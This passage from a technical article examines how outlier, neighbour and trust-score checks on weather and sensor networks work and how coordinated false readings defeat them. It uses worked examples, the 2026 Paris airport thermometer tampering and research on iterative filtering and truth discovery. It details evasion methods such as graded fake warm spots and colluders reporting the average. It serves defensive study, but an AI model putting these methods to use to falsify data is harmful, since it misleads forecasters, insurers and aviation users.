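The maximum z-score does not depend on the size of the false reading. For seven readings, it is 6/√7, or about 2.27. In the district, the false 23 °C has a z-score of 2.09, and a false 100 °C would have one of 2.27. A group needs at least 11 readings before any z-score can exceed 3, and at least 27 before one can exceed 5, the limit that Båserud and colleagues say is usual for outliers in climatology.

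Lowering the limit to 2 would catch the lone false station in this example, but the false reading would still supply most of the spread it is measured against. Leaving the tested reading out of the average and the spread removes the ceiling on its score. A second false station can still distort both, which is why CrowdQC+ uses the median and Qn instead.

### Several quantities at once

Stations often measure more than temperature, and an attacker who changes one quantity may forget another. The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a whole set of values is, given how they normally vary together. For a list of *q* measurements f, its square is

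D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

where μ holds the average of each measurement among the neighbours and Σ holds their variances and covariances. If the measurements are normally distributed, D² follows a chi-square distribution with *q* degrees of freedom, from which the defender can read off a limit.

Suppose temperature and humidity have a correlation of −0.8 between neighbouring stations, so that warmer spots are usually drier. A station that is 1.5 standard deviations warmer and 1.5 drier than its neighbours has a D² of 2.5. One that is equally warm but 1.5 standard deviations more humid has a D² of 22.5, far above the 1% limit of 9.2, although neither its temperature nor its humidity would look odd alone.

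Liu, Cheng and Chen built an early detector on this idea in *Insider Attacker Detection in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2007). At the time, researchers expected sensor networks to consist of cheap battery-powered devices that had to check each other over short-range radio. Each sensor listens to its neighbours and records details such as their readings and how many messages they fail to pass on. It then calculates each neighbour's Mahalanobis distance and announces which ones exceed the limit. The network treats a sensor as an attacker if more than half of the votes about it identify it as one.

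Liu and colleagues used robust estimates of the mean and covariance, which outliers affect much less than the ordinary ones. The ordinary estimates would have had the same problem as the three-sigma rule. When the group includes the tested sensor, D² can't exceed (n − 1)²/n, so with three measurements and a 1% limit of 11.3, a group of fewer than 14 sensors would never produce an alarm.

They tested the scheme in a simulation with 4,096 sensors, each with three measured attributes. The scheme found more than 90% of the attackers when up to 25% of the sensors were misbehaving, provided that each sensor had enough neighbours. Ten direct neighbours were enough in sparse networks, where sensors also used reports about their neighbours' neighbours, but 25 were needed in dense networks, where sensors relied on direct neighbours alone. False alarms did not increase with the number of attackers.

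The result is weaker than it sounds because the simulated attackers were easy to spot. An abnormal attribute differed from the normal one by 20 standard deviations, while the false reading in the seven-station district differs by six. The simulation also placed attackers at random among the honest sensors. With random placement, even if a quarter of all sensors are bad, a group of ten neighbours has a bad majority only about 2% of the time. Attackers clustered in one neighbourhood could form a majority of the voters there while making up a much smaller share of the network.

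### How well the checks perform

MET Norway has tested a newer version of its spatial consistency test on real data. Båserud and Lussana (2021), in *A spatial consistency test for the quality control of meteorological observations*, used 17 high-quality Norwegian stations and predicted their temperatures mostly from nearby citizen stations. In the first experiment, they compared the test's flags for 2020 with the institute's official quality control, which combines several automatic checks with human inspection. The spatial test flagged about 50 of the 75 readings that the official process had corrected.

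Many of the official corrections were tiny. At Bergen and on the island of Utsira, for example, instruments had stuck at values only 0.1 to 0.3 °C from the true temperature. A test for stuck values found these errors, but the spatial test missed them because it was set to tolerate differences of up to 1 °C when the surrounding stations also fitted their predictions. Missing errors this small hardly matters when an attacker wants to move a forecast by several degrees.

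The second experiment is closer to an attack. Båserud and Lussana took readings from February 2020, a month without known errors at these stations, and each hour added an error to the readings of about two stations chosen at random. The errors ranged from 0.1 to 5 °C in both directions. The test found almost none of the errors of 0.1 and 0.5 °C, and at its strictest setting it found nearly all those of 5 °C. The setting made the most difference for errors between these sizes, particularly those of 2 and 3 °C, the size of the false readings in the seven-station district. The test worked better at stations in Oslo, Bergen and Tromsø, which have many neighbours, than at remote ones.

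The strictest setting wrongly flagged 3% of the good readings, and the others less than 1%. Bad readings are rare, so even a low error rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Seventeen stations produce roughly 150,000 hourly readings a year, of which 75 were bad in 2020. If February's rates held all year, the strictest setting would raise about 4,500 false alarms and about 50 correct ones. An operator could discard that many readings automatically, but could not investigate each one as a possible crime.

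The test did much worse on rain. It scored close to 0 at every setting tried, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect detection. Båserud and Lussana planned to try other settings, but a check that works well for temperature clearly needs a lot more work before it can be used on rain gauges.

The February experiment is also of limited use for judging attacks, because the stations were chosen at random. Two stations picked at random from across Norway are seldom neighbours, so each error usually stood alone among genuine readings. The experiment therefore measured how well the test finds separate faults, which is what MET Norway designed it to do.

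Strict checks discard a lot of data. Titan removed 21% of the temperature readings on average, even though Båserud and colleagues believe that the overwhelming majority of citizen observations represent the weather correctly. CrowdQC+ is stricter, and kept roughly 20% of a year of readings from Amsterdam, from nearly 200 of 531 stations. Its predecessor, which had no buddy check, kept 41%, from 281 stations. In Toulouse, the predecessor kept about 55% of the readings and CrowdQC+ kept nearly 30%.

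Removing much of that data was justified. A large group of Amsterdam stations stayed near 0 or −20 °C all year, probably because their owners had put them in fridges or refrigerated warehouses. The remaining readings agreed better with professional stations than those the older package had kept. But the buddy check also removes stations because they are isolated, which is not evidence that their readings are wrong.

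After all the checks, the remaining Amsterdam stations still read warmer than the professional ones on summer afternoons. The sun was probably heating their aluminium cases, which lack a proper radiation shield. Nobody had coordinated these false readings, but comparing neighbouring stations could not expose them, because nearly all the stations were of the same make and a sunlit station's neighbours were often too warm as well.

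### The Paris thermometer

The temperature spikes at Charles de Gaulle airport in April 2026 were an easy case for a neighbour check because a single station disagreed with those around it. People noticed quickly, and members of Infoclimat, a French association of weather enthusiasts, alerted Météo-France after both spikes. So did Ruben Hallali, head of the weather firm HD Rain, who was watching the airport's readings because his company certifies insurance contracts that pay out according to the weather there.

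News reports disagree about what the thermometer showed. The most reliable figures are Insurance Journal's, which come from the station's own data and show rises of 4 °C on the evening of April 6 and 5 °C on April 15. Kennedy and colleagues put the peak at 22 °C on both days, while Travel Extra's *Meteo-France says hairdryer was used to alter temperature readings at Paris CDG* gives 21 °C for one day and 22 °C for the other. The April 15 peak was 21.9 °C, which rounds to 22, but the exact peak on April 6 remains unsettled. Euronews (2026) mistakenly dates the second spike to April 19, possibly because Polymarket switched its Paris bets to Le Bourget airport that day.

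Sources also disagree about the sums won. Kennedy and colleagues report that one user won $14,000 on April 6 and another won $20,000 on April 15. Euronews reports winnings of almost €30,000 on the first day alone, but Travel Extra gives roughly that amount as the total for both days.

On April 15 the temperature had peaked at 18.8 °C in the afternoon, and the winning trader had bet that 18 °C would not be the day's high. The profit was about 180 times the stake, so the market price implied a chance of well under 1%. Bets on the two days totalled about $1.4 million, Insurance Journal reported, and each day's volume was more than double the typical volume for Paris temperature bets that month.

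A temperature of 21.9 °C would have passed any sensible range check, and the rise of 5 °C in 12 minutes would have passed the jump limits used for the professional stations in the CrowdQC+ study. Of the standard checks, only a comparison with other stations would have had a good chance of catching the reading. Under MET Norway's lenient limit for official stations, a 5 °C difference is suspicious if the reading and its predicted value have a combined standard deviation below about 1.4 °C, which is a reasonable requirement where several stations are nearby.

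The neighbours' readings contradicted the spike but did not affect the payouts, because the rules of the bet did not use them. A machine-learning model that takes temperature readings from one station without checking them against its neighbours would be exposed in the same way, as would anyone at the airport who relied on the thermometer. Hallali pointed out that crews and controllers use the station's data for take-offs and landings, and that an error "can be dangerous".

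In its complaint to the airport police, Météo-France alleged tampering with an automated data processing system. According to Travel Extra's headline, the agency said someone used a hairdryer, but the agency's published statements do not mention one. NPR reported that local meteorologists had ruled out a natural cause. Court officials declined to comment, and the press reports from late April mentioned no arrest or charge.

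In July, France's gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block Polymarket (Mamudi, 2026, *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity*). It is unclear whether the weather bets contributed to that decision.

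## Why neighbours can agree on a false reading

Neighbour checks treat agreement between stations as evidence that their readings are correct, because independent errors rarely coincide. This catches a lone false reading like the Paris spike, but an attacker can make several false readings agree, and quite a few ordinary faults also affect neighbouring sensors together.

### The assumption of independent errors

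Krishnamachari and Iyengar made the assumption explicit in *Distributed Bayesian Algorithms for Fault-Tolerant Event Region Detection in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2004), which they believed was the first paper to propose a way for sensor networks to tell faults from events. Each sensor gives a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a chemical's concentration is above some level, and compares it with its neighbours' answers. Krishnamachari and Iyengar proved that, on average, the fewest errors remain if each sensor keeps its answer when at least half of its neighbours agree and reverses it otherwise.

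With four neighbours and a 10% chance that any given sensor is faulty, this rule corrects about 95% of the faults. It also reverses the answers of the 0.4% of correct sensors that have three or four faulty neighbours. Both figures assume that the faults are independent. If an attacker controls three of the four neighbours and makes them disagree with an honest sensor, that sensor will reverse its answer every time.

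Krishnamachari and Iyengar thought it reasonable to assume that sensors fail independently because, they argued, failures come mainly from manufacturing flaws and do not depend on where a sensor is placed. But sensors from the same factory can share a flaw, and a network's owner may well buy them all together.

Suppose each station in the seven-station district gives a bad reading in one hour out of 100, independently of the others. Four or more would then be wrong in the same hour about once in 330 years, so an operator who sees four stations report 23 °C would have good reason to believe them. But this calculation assumes independent errors, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who chooses which four stations to falsify, or to faults with a shared cause. Even if a shared cause made four stations fail together only once every ten years, that would be 33 times as often as independent errors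 would coincide.

The Swedish weather service's check for citizen weather stations treats similar readings from enough neighbours as "probably trustworthy", according to Medeiros in *Quality Control Tools for Observations from Personal Weather Stations*. Medeiros acknowledges that if enough people in a neighbourhood put their outdoor sensors indoors, the program will accept 20 °C at midnight in the Swedish winter.

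Medeiros expects this to be rare, and in the data he examined it seems to have been. In readings from around midnight at the start of January 2, 2020, the program removed everything above 6 °C. It was also wasteful, rejecting 69% of the citizen readings and, in a second run, 39% of official readings that the weather service had already approved. Medeiros then copied the approved readings and replaced 15% of each local group with indoor temperatures. The program found all the replacements, but 85% of every group was still correct, so the test could not show what happens when most of a group is wrong.

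### Four false stations out of seven

Suppose the aggregator compares each station in the district with the median of the other six and raises an alarm if they differ by more than 2 °C. Ignoring noise, honest stations read 20 °C and compromised ones read 23 °C.

| Compromised stations | Difference for a false station | Difference for an honest station | Stations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 °C | 0 °C | The false one |
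| 2 | 3.0 °C | 0 °C | Both false ones |
| 3 | 3.0 °C | 1.5 °C | All three false ones |
| 4 | 1.5 °C | 3.0 °C | All three honest ones |
| 5 | 0 °C | 3.0 °C | Both honest ones |

The result reverses when a fourth station is false. Each false station then has three false neighbours and three honest ones, and it passes because the median of all six is 21.5 °C. The honest stations fail because each has four false neighbours and two honest ones, with a median of 23 °C. This can also happen with noisy readings. In the readings used earlier to compare the mean and the median, the four false stations differ from their neighbours by 0.8 to 1.8 °C, while the honest ones differ by 2.1 to 3.5 °C.

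If the aggregator discards the flagged stations, the error in the district estimate rises to 2.82 °C, compared with 1.66 °C when no check is run. Discarding only the worst station and then repeating the comparison doesn't help, because the remaining honest stations are outnumbered by even more.

With four stations, the attacker could raise the false offset to 4 °C before the false readings failed the check. With five, the median reading of a false station's neighbours is also false, so this check would pass an offset of any size. A separate range check would still reject impossible temperatures.

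A check against the neighbours' average fails more gradually. With three compromised stations, each false reading is exactly 2 °C from the average of the other six, so whether it passes depends on noise. The attacker can therefore begin to evade this check with fewer than half of the stations.

The same four stations can conceal an event. Suppose a burst of hot air warms the whole district to 23 °C, but the compromised stations keep reporting 20 °C. The check flags the three uncompromised stations because they recorded the heat. To an operator, the district would appear to have normal weather and three broken thermometers.

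### Masking and swamping

Some checks fail even when most stations report correct readings. *Detection and treatment of outliers for multivariate robust loss reserving* (2022), a paper on insurance statistics, describes two ways outliers can make a detection method fail. In masking, they distort the reference used for comparison so much that they no longer stand out. In swamping, the distortion makes correct readings look like outliers.

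The z-score is an easy place to see masking. If *k* of *n* stations have the same false offset and the rest agree exactly, each false station has a z-score of

z = √[(n − 1)(n − k) / (n·k)]

Suppose each of seven stations is scored by its distance from the group mean in sample standard deviations, the honest stations agree, and the false ones share the same offset. Whatever the size of the offset, a single false station scores 2.27, the highest score possible in a group of seven. Two false stations score only 1.46 each, and three score 1.07. With four, the false stations score 0.80 and the honest ones score 1.07.

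Leaving the tested station out of the calculation, as the Norwegian program Titan does in its buddy check, only partly solves the problem. In the earlier example, a lone false reading of 23.0 °C was 5.7 standard deviations from the average of its neighbours. If the station at 20.4 °C also falsely reports 23.4 °C, the first station's score falls to 1.7, below Titan's limit of 2. The second station scores 2.2 and fails. Titan then repeats the check without the second station, and the first station fails too.

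If a third station reports 22.6 °C instead of 19.6 °C, the highest score among the false stations is 1.6 and all three pass. They pass because the false readings have inflated the standard deviation, even though four of the seven stations are still honest. The median check with a fixed limit of 2 °C would catch all three. It would also flag the coldest honest station, whose 19.3 °C is now 2.35 °C below the median of its neighbours, a mild case of swamping.

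*Multiple Influential Point Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces* (2016) describes masking and swamping as a general difficulty for methods that leave out one data point at a time. In its simulations, one such test, designed to flag 5% of ordinary points by mistake, flagged almost all of them in the worst cases. In simulations reported in *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015), masking was worse when the outliers were close together in value than when they were spread out, and it affected robust statistics less. Coordinated false readings are usually close together, because the attacker wants them to support each other.

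### A false warm spot with gentle edges

False readings don't all have to be equal, though. Suppose a row of stations along a valley all have the same true temperature, and the aggregator compares each station's reading with the average of its two neighbours' readings. An attacker raises the readings of five consecutive stations by 1.5, 3, 4.5, 3 and 1.5 °C.

| Station | False offset | Average offset of its two neighbours | Difference |
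|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 °C | 0.75 °C | −0.75 °C |
| A | 1.5 °C | 1.5 °C | 0 °C |
| B | 3 °C | 3 °C | 0 °C |
| C | 4.5 °C | 3 °C | 1.5 °C |
| D | 3 °C | 3 °C | 0 °C |
| E | 1.5 °C | 1.5 °C | 0 °C |
| Honest | 0 °C | 0.75 °C | −0.75 °C |

Every station is within the 2 °C limit, even though station C is wrong by 4.5 °C. If the attacker had added 4.5 °C to all five stations, A and E would each have differed from their neighbours by 2.25 °C and failed the check, as would the unaltered stations beside them.

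The check limits how sharply the temperature changes from one station to the next, but not how far it can rise in total. With two more compromised stations, the attacker could continue the same slope to a peak of 6 °C without increasing any of the differences. Since C and both of its neighbours are compromised, the attacker can choose all three readings exactly, so noise can't push C over the limit.

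Comparing C with two stations on each side instead of one gives a difference of 2.25 °C, which is enough to trigger an alarm. But real warm spots often have gentle edges too, so a wider comparison will also flag some of those.

### How many independent witnesses

Agreement between stations deserves less weight when their errors are correlated. Suppose the errors of *n* stations each have variance σ² and any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is σ²·[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. It would be σ²/m for *m* independent stations, so the correlated ones are worth

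m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent stations. Here ρ is the correlation between the errors, not between the temperatures themselves.

If the correlation ρ is 0.5, the district's seven stations give as much information as 1.75 independent ones. The standard error of their average is 0.38 °C, compared with 0.19 °C if they were independent. Adding more stations hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is two. Even at a correlation of 0.1, 50 stations are equivalent to 8.5 independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived bounds of this kind and described them as "remarkably low".

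The formula is useful for planning a network, but it can mislead during an attack. An operator would normally estimate ρ from past readings. If nobody had tampered with those readings and their errors were independent, the estimate would be near zero and the district would appear to have seven independent sources. In an attack, one person chooses all four false offsets, so those four stations should count as one source against the three unaffected stations. The operator can't correct the count without knowing which four stations to group together.

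### Ordinary causes of shared errors

Many shared errors have nothing to do with an attack. The citizen stations in Amsterdam shared an error because the sun warmed them, and a faulty software update could similarly affect every station of one make.

The UK Met Office checks citizen stations against official ones, typically within 20 km, but this also has limits. Norwood-Brown and Molyneux (2022), in *Examination of a 'bias correction scheme' as a QC tool for PWS*, note that a 20 °C error caused by direct sunlight is easy to remove, but a 1 °C error from a nearby warm wall at night is very hard to distinguish from a naturally warmer location. They expect small offsets to be especially hard to find when "common to a network". In Cambridgeshire in August 2020, the citizen stations generally read slightly warmer than the official ones, probably because the citizen stations had smaller radiation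 shields and stood in gardens.

Shared errors can also make a computer reject the only correct sensor. Airbus A320-family aircraft have three sensors that measure the angle at which air meets the wing. The German Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation reports that an A321 carrying 109 people was climbing out of Bilbao on November 5, 2014. *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* describes how two of its sensors froze at about 4.5°. The flight computers acted on these readings and pushed the nose down, and the plane lost 4,000 feet. About a minute into the descent, a computer rejected the third sensor, which was still working, because it disagreed with the other two.

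The crew regained control and, on advice from the ground, switched off one of the units that processed the frozen readings. They landed safely in Munich. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2015), required airlines to add an emergency procedure to their flight manuals.

In an earlier A320 accident near Perpignan, the shared cause was maintenance. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that water entered two of the sensors when the aircraft was rinsed three days before the flight, then froze at high altitude. More sensors would have given little protection if the rinsing had let water into them too.

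Google's earthquake warnings show that sensors can share an error even in a very large network. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) explains that the system uses the motion sensors in Android phones. When a stationary phone detects shaking that could be the first wave of an earthquake, it sends a signal and a rough location to a server. The server compares signals from many phones before issuing an alert, since any one phone may shake for other reasons.

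Google's smartphone earthquake warning system had issued 1,279 alerts by March 2024, of which only three were false, according to Live Science's *Google has turned 2 billion smartphones into a global earthquake warning system*. Thunderstorms caused two of the false alerts, and the third followed a mass notification that made many phones vibrate. In all three cases, the motion sensors may have correctly detected shaking that no earthquake had caused. More phones in the same places would probably have made the false alerts more convincing.

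A larger false alarm followed on February 14, 2025, when phones in São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro received two alerts for earthquakes off the Brazilian coast. Brazil's seismometers, which can detect tremors below magnitude 2, recorded nothing, according to Agência Brasil's *National Observatory sees no sign of earthquake announced by Google* (2025). Sergio Fontes, who coordinates the country's seismographic network, suggested that Google might not have calibrated the system correctly for Brazil. Google switched off the alerts there while it investigated, but it had not given an exact cause when Bonggolto reported the shutdown in *Google shuts down its earthquake alerts in Brazil after a warning failure*. It is therefore uncertain whether this was another case of many phones shaking together.

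These failures are rare compared with the system's successes. *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month over three years. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports a precision of 99% during a magnitude 6.2 earthquake in Turkey in 2025. Agreement among phones is usually good evidence of an earthquake, because few other things shake so many of them at once. But these figures come from ordinary use and don't measure how the system would perform against coordinated false signals.

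### A real storm or a fabricated one

A local storm can make a small group of stations agree with each other but not with the rest of the network, so an operator who distrusts every such group could reject accurate readings. Illiano (2018), in *Ensuring the resilience of wireless sensor networks to malicious data injections*, points out that false readings meant to fabricate or conceal an event are plausible by design, especially when an attacker coordinates several sensors. Earlier detection methods assumed that genuine readings follow highly predictable patterns, but real events break those patterns.

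Suppose real storms affect the district ten times a year and an attacker fabricates one every ten years. If the real and fabricated readings look the same, a rule that deletes all such clusters will delete 100 real storms for every false one. For a flood-warning service, that would be far worse than the attack. But if the rule accepts every cluster, the attack always succeeds.

A large storm is harder to fake than a small shower that affects three or four rain gauges, because it leaves a much more detailed record. When thunderstorms crossed Cambridgeshire in August 2020, Norwood-Brown and Molyneux found that the air pressure dipped and then rose sharply, first at stations in the south-east and then in the north-west. The stations covered about 30 km, and the delays between them showed the storms' speed and direction. An attacker would have to reproduce these delays at many stations, and would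 probably have to falsify temperature as well as pressure.

The Met Office's check kept most of the temperature readings during this storm, so a check doesn't necessarily reject correct readings when the weather changes quickly. It did worse with places that are always unusual. One of the Met Office's own stations, high on a mountain, failed repeatedly because nearby stations were generally much warmer, even though it was well maintained and its readings were correct. A model trained only on readings that passed the check would have few examples of how cold that mountain gets.

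### When colluding sensors defeat a vote

In *FAIR*, De Cristofaro, Bohli and Westhoff (2009) simulated collusion in a network of 100 sensors, some of which also acted as aggregators. On average, four aggregators separately combined the readings from the same part of the network. The system gave the result a higher quality score when the aggregators agreed, and treated results scoring above 0.8 as safe to use.

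The score worked well against uncoordinated attackers, who reported random values between 10% and 90% of the correct one. It fell as the final result became less accurate. The researchers then had all the attackers report exactly half the correct value. At first the score still fell as the number of attackers grew, but once about 30% of the nodes were compromised, it began to rise again, so adding more attackers made the network look more trustworthy.

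A vote fails at 30% instead of 50% because each vote involved only a few nodes. If 30% of the nodes are compromised at random, about 8% of groups of four have at least three compromised nodes, and another 26% are evenly split. An attacker who can choose which nodes to compromise doesn't have to rely on such groups forming by chance. When De Cristofaro and colleagues let the attackers concentrate on one level of the network, the score was almost useless for judging whether the result was accurate.

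These attackers falsified combined values rather than the original readings, so the 30% figure doesn't apply directly to a weather network. However, any vote among a few neighbours has the same weakness.

### Asking more distant neighbours

One possible defence is to compare each station with more of the network, so that honest stations regain their majority. Fiore, Casetti and colleagues (2010), in *Secure Neighbor Position Discovery in VANETs*, tested a version of this on simulated cars that report their positions to each other. Each car measures its distance to others from the travel time of radio signals, and nearby cars share their own measurements. If more than half of the comparisons involving a car are inconsistent, the system classifies its position as false.

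The system withstands the simplest form of collusion as long as honest cars make up a majority of the neighbours shared by the checking car and the attacker. It needs a slightly larger honest majority to withstand more elaborate attacks. An honest car surrounded mostly by attackers can be classified as false, like the three honest stations in the district.

Fiore and colleagues used realistic traffic data from Zurich to test checks between neighbouring cars. Increasing the radio range from 50 to 500 m raised the average number of neighbours from 8 to about 105. With 5% of the cars compromised, the larger range made the checks more reliable. At a range of 250 m, colluding groups had a negligible effect, mainly because so many other cars were nearby.

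A wider comparison would also stop the attack on the district. If the aggregator added two honest outside stations that also read 20 °C, each false station would have five honest neighbours and three false ones. All four false stations would then fail, and the honest ones would pass. If the aggregator compared every station with all the others in the network, the attacker would need to control 26 of the 50 stations to reverse the result.

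Checking against distant sensors is less accurate for weather stations than for cars. A radio signal can help verify a car's position from anywhere within range, but a thermometer 50 km away measures different air. Suppose the temperature predicted from distant stations differs from the district's true temperature by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C. Keeping the 2 °C limit would then flag about 21% of honest readings, instead of one in 4,700. Restoring the original false-alarm rate would require a limit of almost 6 °C, and an attacker's false 3 °C offset would usually go undetected.

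The right distance therefore depends on the size of the events the network has to detect. If a thunderstorm cools the whole district by 8 °C, the seven stations will agree and pass a local check. A network-wide check with a 6 °C limit will flag all seven, just as it would if an attacker had lowered their readings by the same amount.

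## Trust scores and how colluding sensors capture them

Comparing a station with distant ones brings in more genuine readings but makes the comparison less accurate. Another approach keeps the comparison local and gives sensors that seem reliable more weight, called a trust score or reputation. Trust scores work well against faulty sensors and attackers who act separately. But colluding sensors can get high scores by confirming each other's readings, or by reporting correctly until the attack begins.

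### Iterative filtering

Given each sensor's error variance, the aggregator could weight that sensor's readings by the inverse of the variance, as in the district estimate that included a forecast. Rezvani, Ignjatovic and colleagues (2014) prove in *Credibility Propagation for Robust Data Aggregation in WSNs* that these weights give the most precise average when errors are independent and normally distributed. But the variances are seldom known, and a sensor's errors can't be measured without the true temperature.

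Iterative filtering estimates the temperature and the weights together. It comes from research on rating systems, where some reviewers are more reliable than others. *Iterative Filtering for a Dynamical Reputation System* (2007) is an early example. In the version for sensors that Rezvani and colleagues describe, the aggregator takes a block of *T* readings from each sensor and does the following:

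1. Give every sensor a weight of 1.
2. For each time *t*, calculate the weighted average of the readings, r_t = Σ w_i·x_{i,t} / Σ w_i.
3. Calculate each sensor's mean squared distance from these averages, d_i = (1/T)·Σ (x_{i,t} − r_t)².
4. Give each sensor a new weight, w_i = 1/d_i.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the averages stop changing.

A sensor whose readings are far from the average loses weight. This moves the average towards the other sensors' readings, so the distant sensor is even further from it in the next round. The final weights serve as trust scores.

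### How a third false sensor captures the estimate

Rezvani and colleagues ran the algorithm on ten temperatures from the Intel Lab dataset, after replacing some of them with false ones.

| | Two false readings | Three false readings |
|---|---|---|
| False readings | 13.20 and 13.56 °C | 13.20, 13.56 and 18.45 °C |
| Average of the honest sensors | 19.79 °C | 19.90 °C |
| Plain average of all ten | 18.51 °C | 18.45 °C |
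| Result of iterative filtering | 19.45 °C | 18.45 °C |

With two false readings, the algorithm works as intended. It starts from the plain average, which is more than 1 °C too low, but one round of reweighting raises the estimate to 19.34 °C. The two sensors that sent the false readings end up with almost no influence.

The third false reading, 18.45 °C, is the average of the other nine, so adding it doesn't change the plain average. This sensor's distance from the average is therefore almost zero, and its weight in the next round is about 625 million, while no honest sensor has a weight above 1.02. The algorithm settles on 18.45 °C and rates the honest sensors as unreliable. It also gives the two sensors at 13 °C low weights, but they have already distorted the starting average. The attack makes iterative filtering return the plain average, which it was meant to improve on.

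Some algebra shows why the estimate can't escape. Suppose it is a small distance ε from the reading of sensor *i*. That sensor's weight is 1/ε², which is far larger than the others, and after the next round the distance is roughly

ε_new ≈ ε² · Σ 1/(x_j − x_i)

with the sum running over the other sensors. Once ε is small enough, each round makes it much smaller. The estimate can therefore settle on the reading of any sensor, honest or not, if it starts close enough to it.

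This happens without an attack too. In another trace, Rezvani and colleagues used three successive readings from each of eight unaltered sensors. The plain averages were 19.36, 19.67 and 19.81 °C. After six rounds the algorithm returned 19.42, 19.41 and 19.42 °C, which were exactly the second sensor's readings, so it had effectively ignored the other seven. Longer blocks make this accident less likely, because an honest sensor won't stay that close to the average for hundreds of readings, but an attacker can keep a colluding sensor that close by listening to the honest sensors and calculating the average each time.

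Rezvani and colleagues attribute the attack's success mainly to the equal starting weights. The reciprocal in step 4 seems just as important, since it lets one sensor's weight grow without limit. Adding the district stations' noise variance of 0.25 to every distance before taking the reciprocal would cap each weight at 4. The algorithm's estimate from the ten readings would then rise from 18.45 °C to about 19.8 °C, close to the average of the honest sensors. An attacker with more sensors could still set several of their readings near the false value.

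Rezvani and colleagues also tested a gentler affine rule, in which the weight falls in a straight line to zero for the most distant sensor. It resisted the collusion attack better than the reciprocal rule, but was much less accurate when compromised sensors reported extreme values without colluding. The reciprocal rule handles extreme values well because it sharply cuts the weights of the sensors that report them, and colluding sensors exploit the same property.

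A neighbour check before the filtering can also help. In the seven-station district, suppose one compromised station reports 29 °C and another reports 21.4 °C, the average of the other six. Iterative filtering alone would settle on 21.4 °C. A check that rejects readings more than 2 °C from the median would remove the station at 29 °C but pass the one at 21.4 °C. Without the extreme reading, 21.4 °C is no longer near the average, so the algorithm would settle on 20.2 °C, an honest reading. This defence still requires most stations in the district to be honest.

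### Better starting weights and a test of the errors

Rezvani and colleagues proposed a repair in their 2013 report, and Rezvani and colleagues published a journal version in 2015. It starts from an estimate of each sensor's errors instead of equal weights. The true temperature is the same for two sensors in a cluster, so it cancels when the aggregator subtracts one reading from the other:

x_{i,t} − x_{j,t} = e_{i,t} − e_{j,t}

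The average of this difference over a block estimates the difference between the two sensors' biases, the constant parts of their errors. The variance of the difference estimates the sum of their noise variances. With these figures for every pair, the aggregator can solve for the bias and noise variance of each sensor. It then calculates a weighted average and starts the iterative filtering from that average.

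Even with better starting weights, attackers could still distort the result considerably, so the repair also checks how each sensor's errors (its differences from the filtered estimate) are distributed. An honest sensor's errors have many small independent causes and should roughly follow a normal distribution, unlike those of a sensor that keeps reporting the distorted average. The aggregator applies the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures how far a set of values departs from a given distribution, and discards the sensors that fail. It then recalculates the weighted average from the rest without iterative filtering, because filtering often made the estimate worse when only honest errors remained.

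Rezvani and colleagues tested the repair on simulated data, because real datasets do not record the true temperature. They used 20 sensors with 400 readings each, and up to eight colluders. The original reciprocal algorithm settled on the false value after about five rounds. With the new starting weights, it took about 29 rounds and gave a reasonably accurate result. The test of error shapes found all the colluders, and about 97% of the sensors it flagged were compromised. When there was no attack, it wrongly discarded between 1% and 5% of the sensors, depending on the settings. At 5%, a network of 20 would lose one uncompromised sensor in a typical block.

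The repair assumes that sensors' errors are independent, that they are normally distributed, and that the sensors' biases average zero. In simulations with correlated errors, accuracy fell, but the repaired reciprocal algorithm still did better than the original.

The assumption about biases is a bigger problem. Suppose four of the district's seven stations add a constant 3 °C to their real readings. Comparing stations shows two groups 3 °C apart, but not which group is right. Forcing the biases to average zero assigns +1.29 °C to the four false stations and −1.71 °C to the other three. Subtracting these biases brings every station to about 21.71 °C, the same answer as a plain average. The test of error shapes would not help either, because it allows for a constant bias and the false readings keep the natural noise of the real ones.

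Tests that look for signs of coordination can work well until the attacker learns what they measure. One such test failed in federated learning, in which participants train a shared model by sending updates to it instead of their data. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) simulated hospitals training a model while an attacker joined under several fake identities. A defence called FoolsGold gives little weight to participants whose updates are too similar. It completely stopped fake participants that sent identical updates, even when they made up 60% of the group. It failed once each fake participant added its own random noise, which made their updates look less alike than those of the honest hospitals.

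### Collusion in crowdsensing

In crowdsensing, volunteers or paid workers collect readings with their phones. The organiser usually can't check each phone, so truth discovery methods weight participants by how well their readings agree. One of the best known, CRH, works much like iterative filtering. It starts from the plain average, but weights each participant by the logarithm of the reciprocal of their reading's distance from the estimate, so the weight rises more slowly as the reading approaches the estimate.

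*Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) showed that CRH and similar methods are vulnerable to attackers who calculate which values will cause the largest error. Newer designs can have the same weakness. *Fine-Grained Personalized Data Aggregation Scheme with High Quality and Privacy Protection*, which combines truth discovery with encryption, acknowledges that coordinated attackers "could exploit the reweighting loop".

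Maguluri, Kommuri and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Typing as a PostgreSQL Table Access Method*, measured how many colluders it takes to defeat four truth-discovery methods, using data other than sensor readings. In one experiment, they took judgements by 85 online workers about whether short texts were positive or negative, with 20 judgements per text, and added fake workers who all gave the same wrong answer. The table gives the share of texts that each method labelled correctly.

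| Method | 1 fake worker per text | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRH | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| CATD | 96% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| ACCU | 96% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| TruthFinder | 91% | 56% | 49% | 48% |

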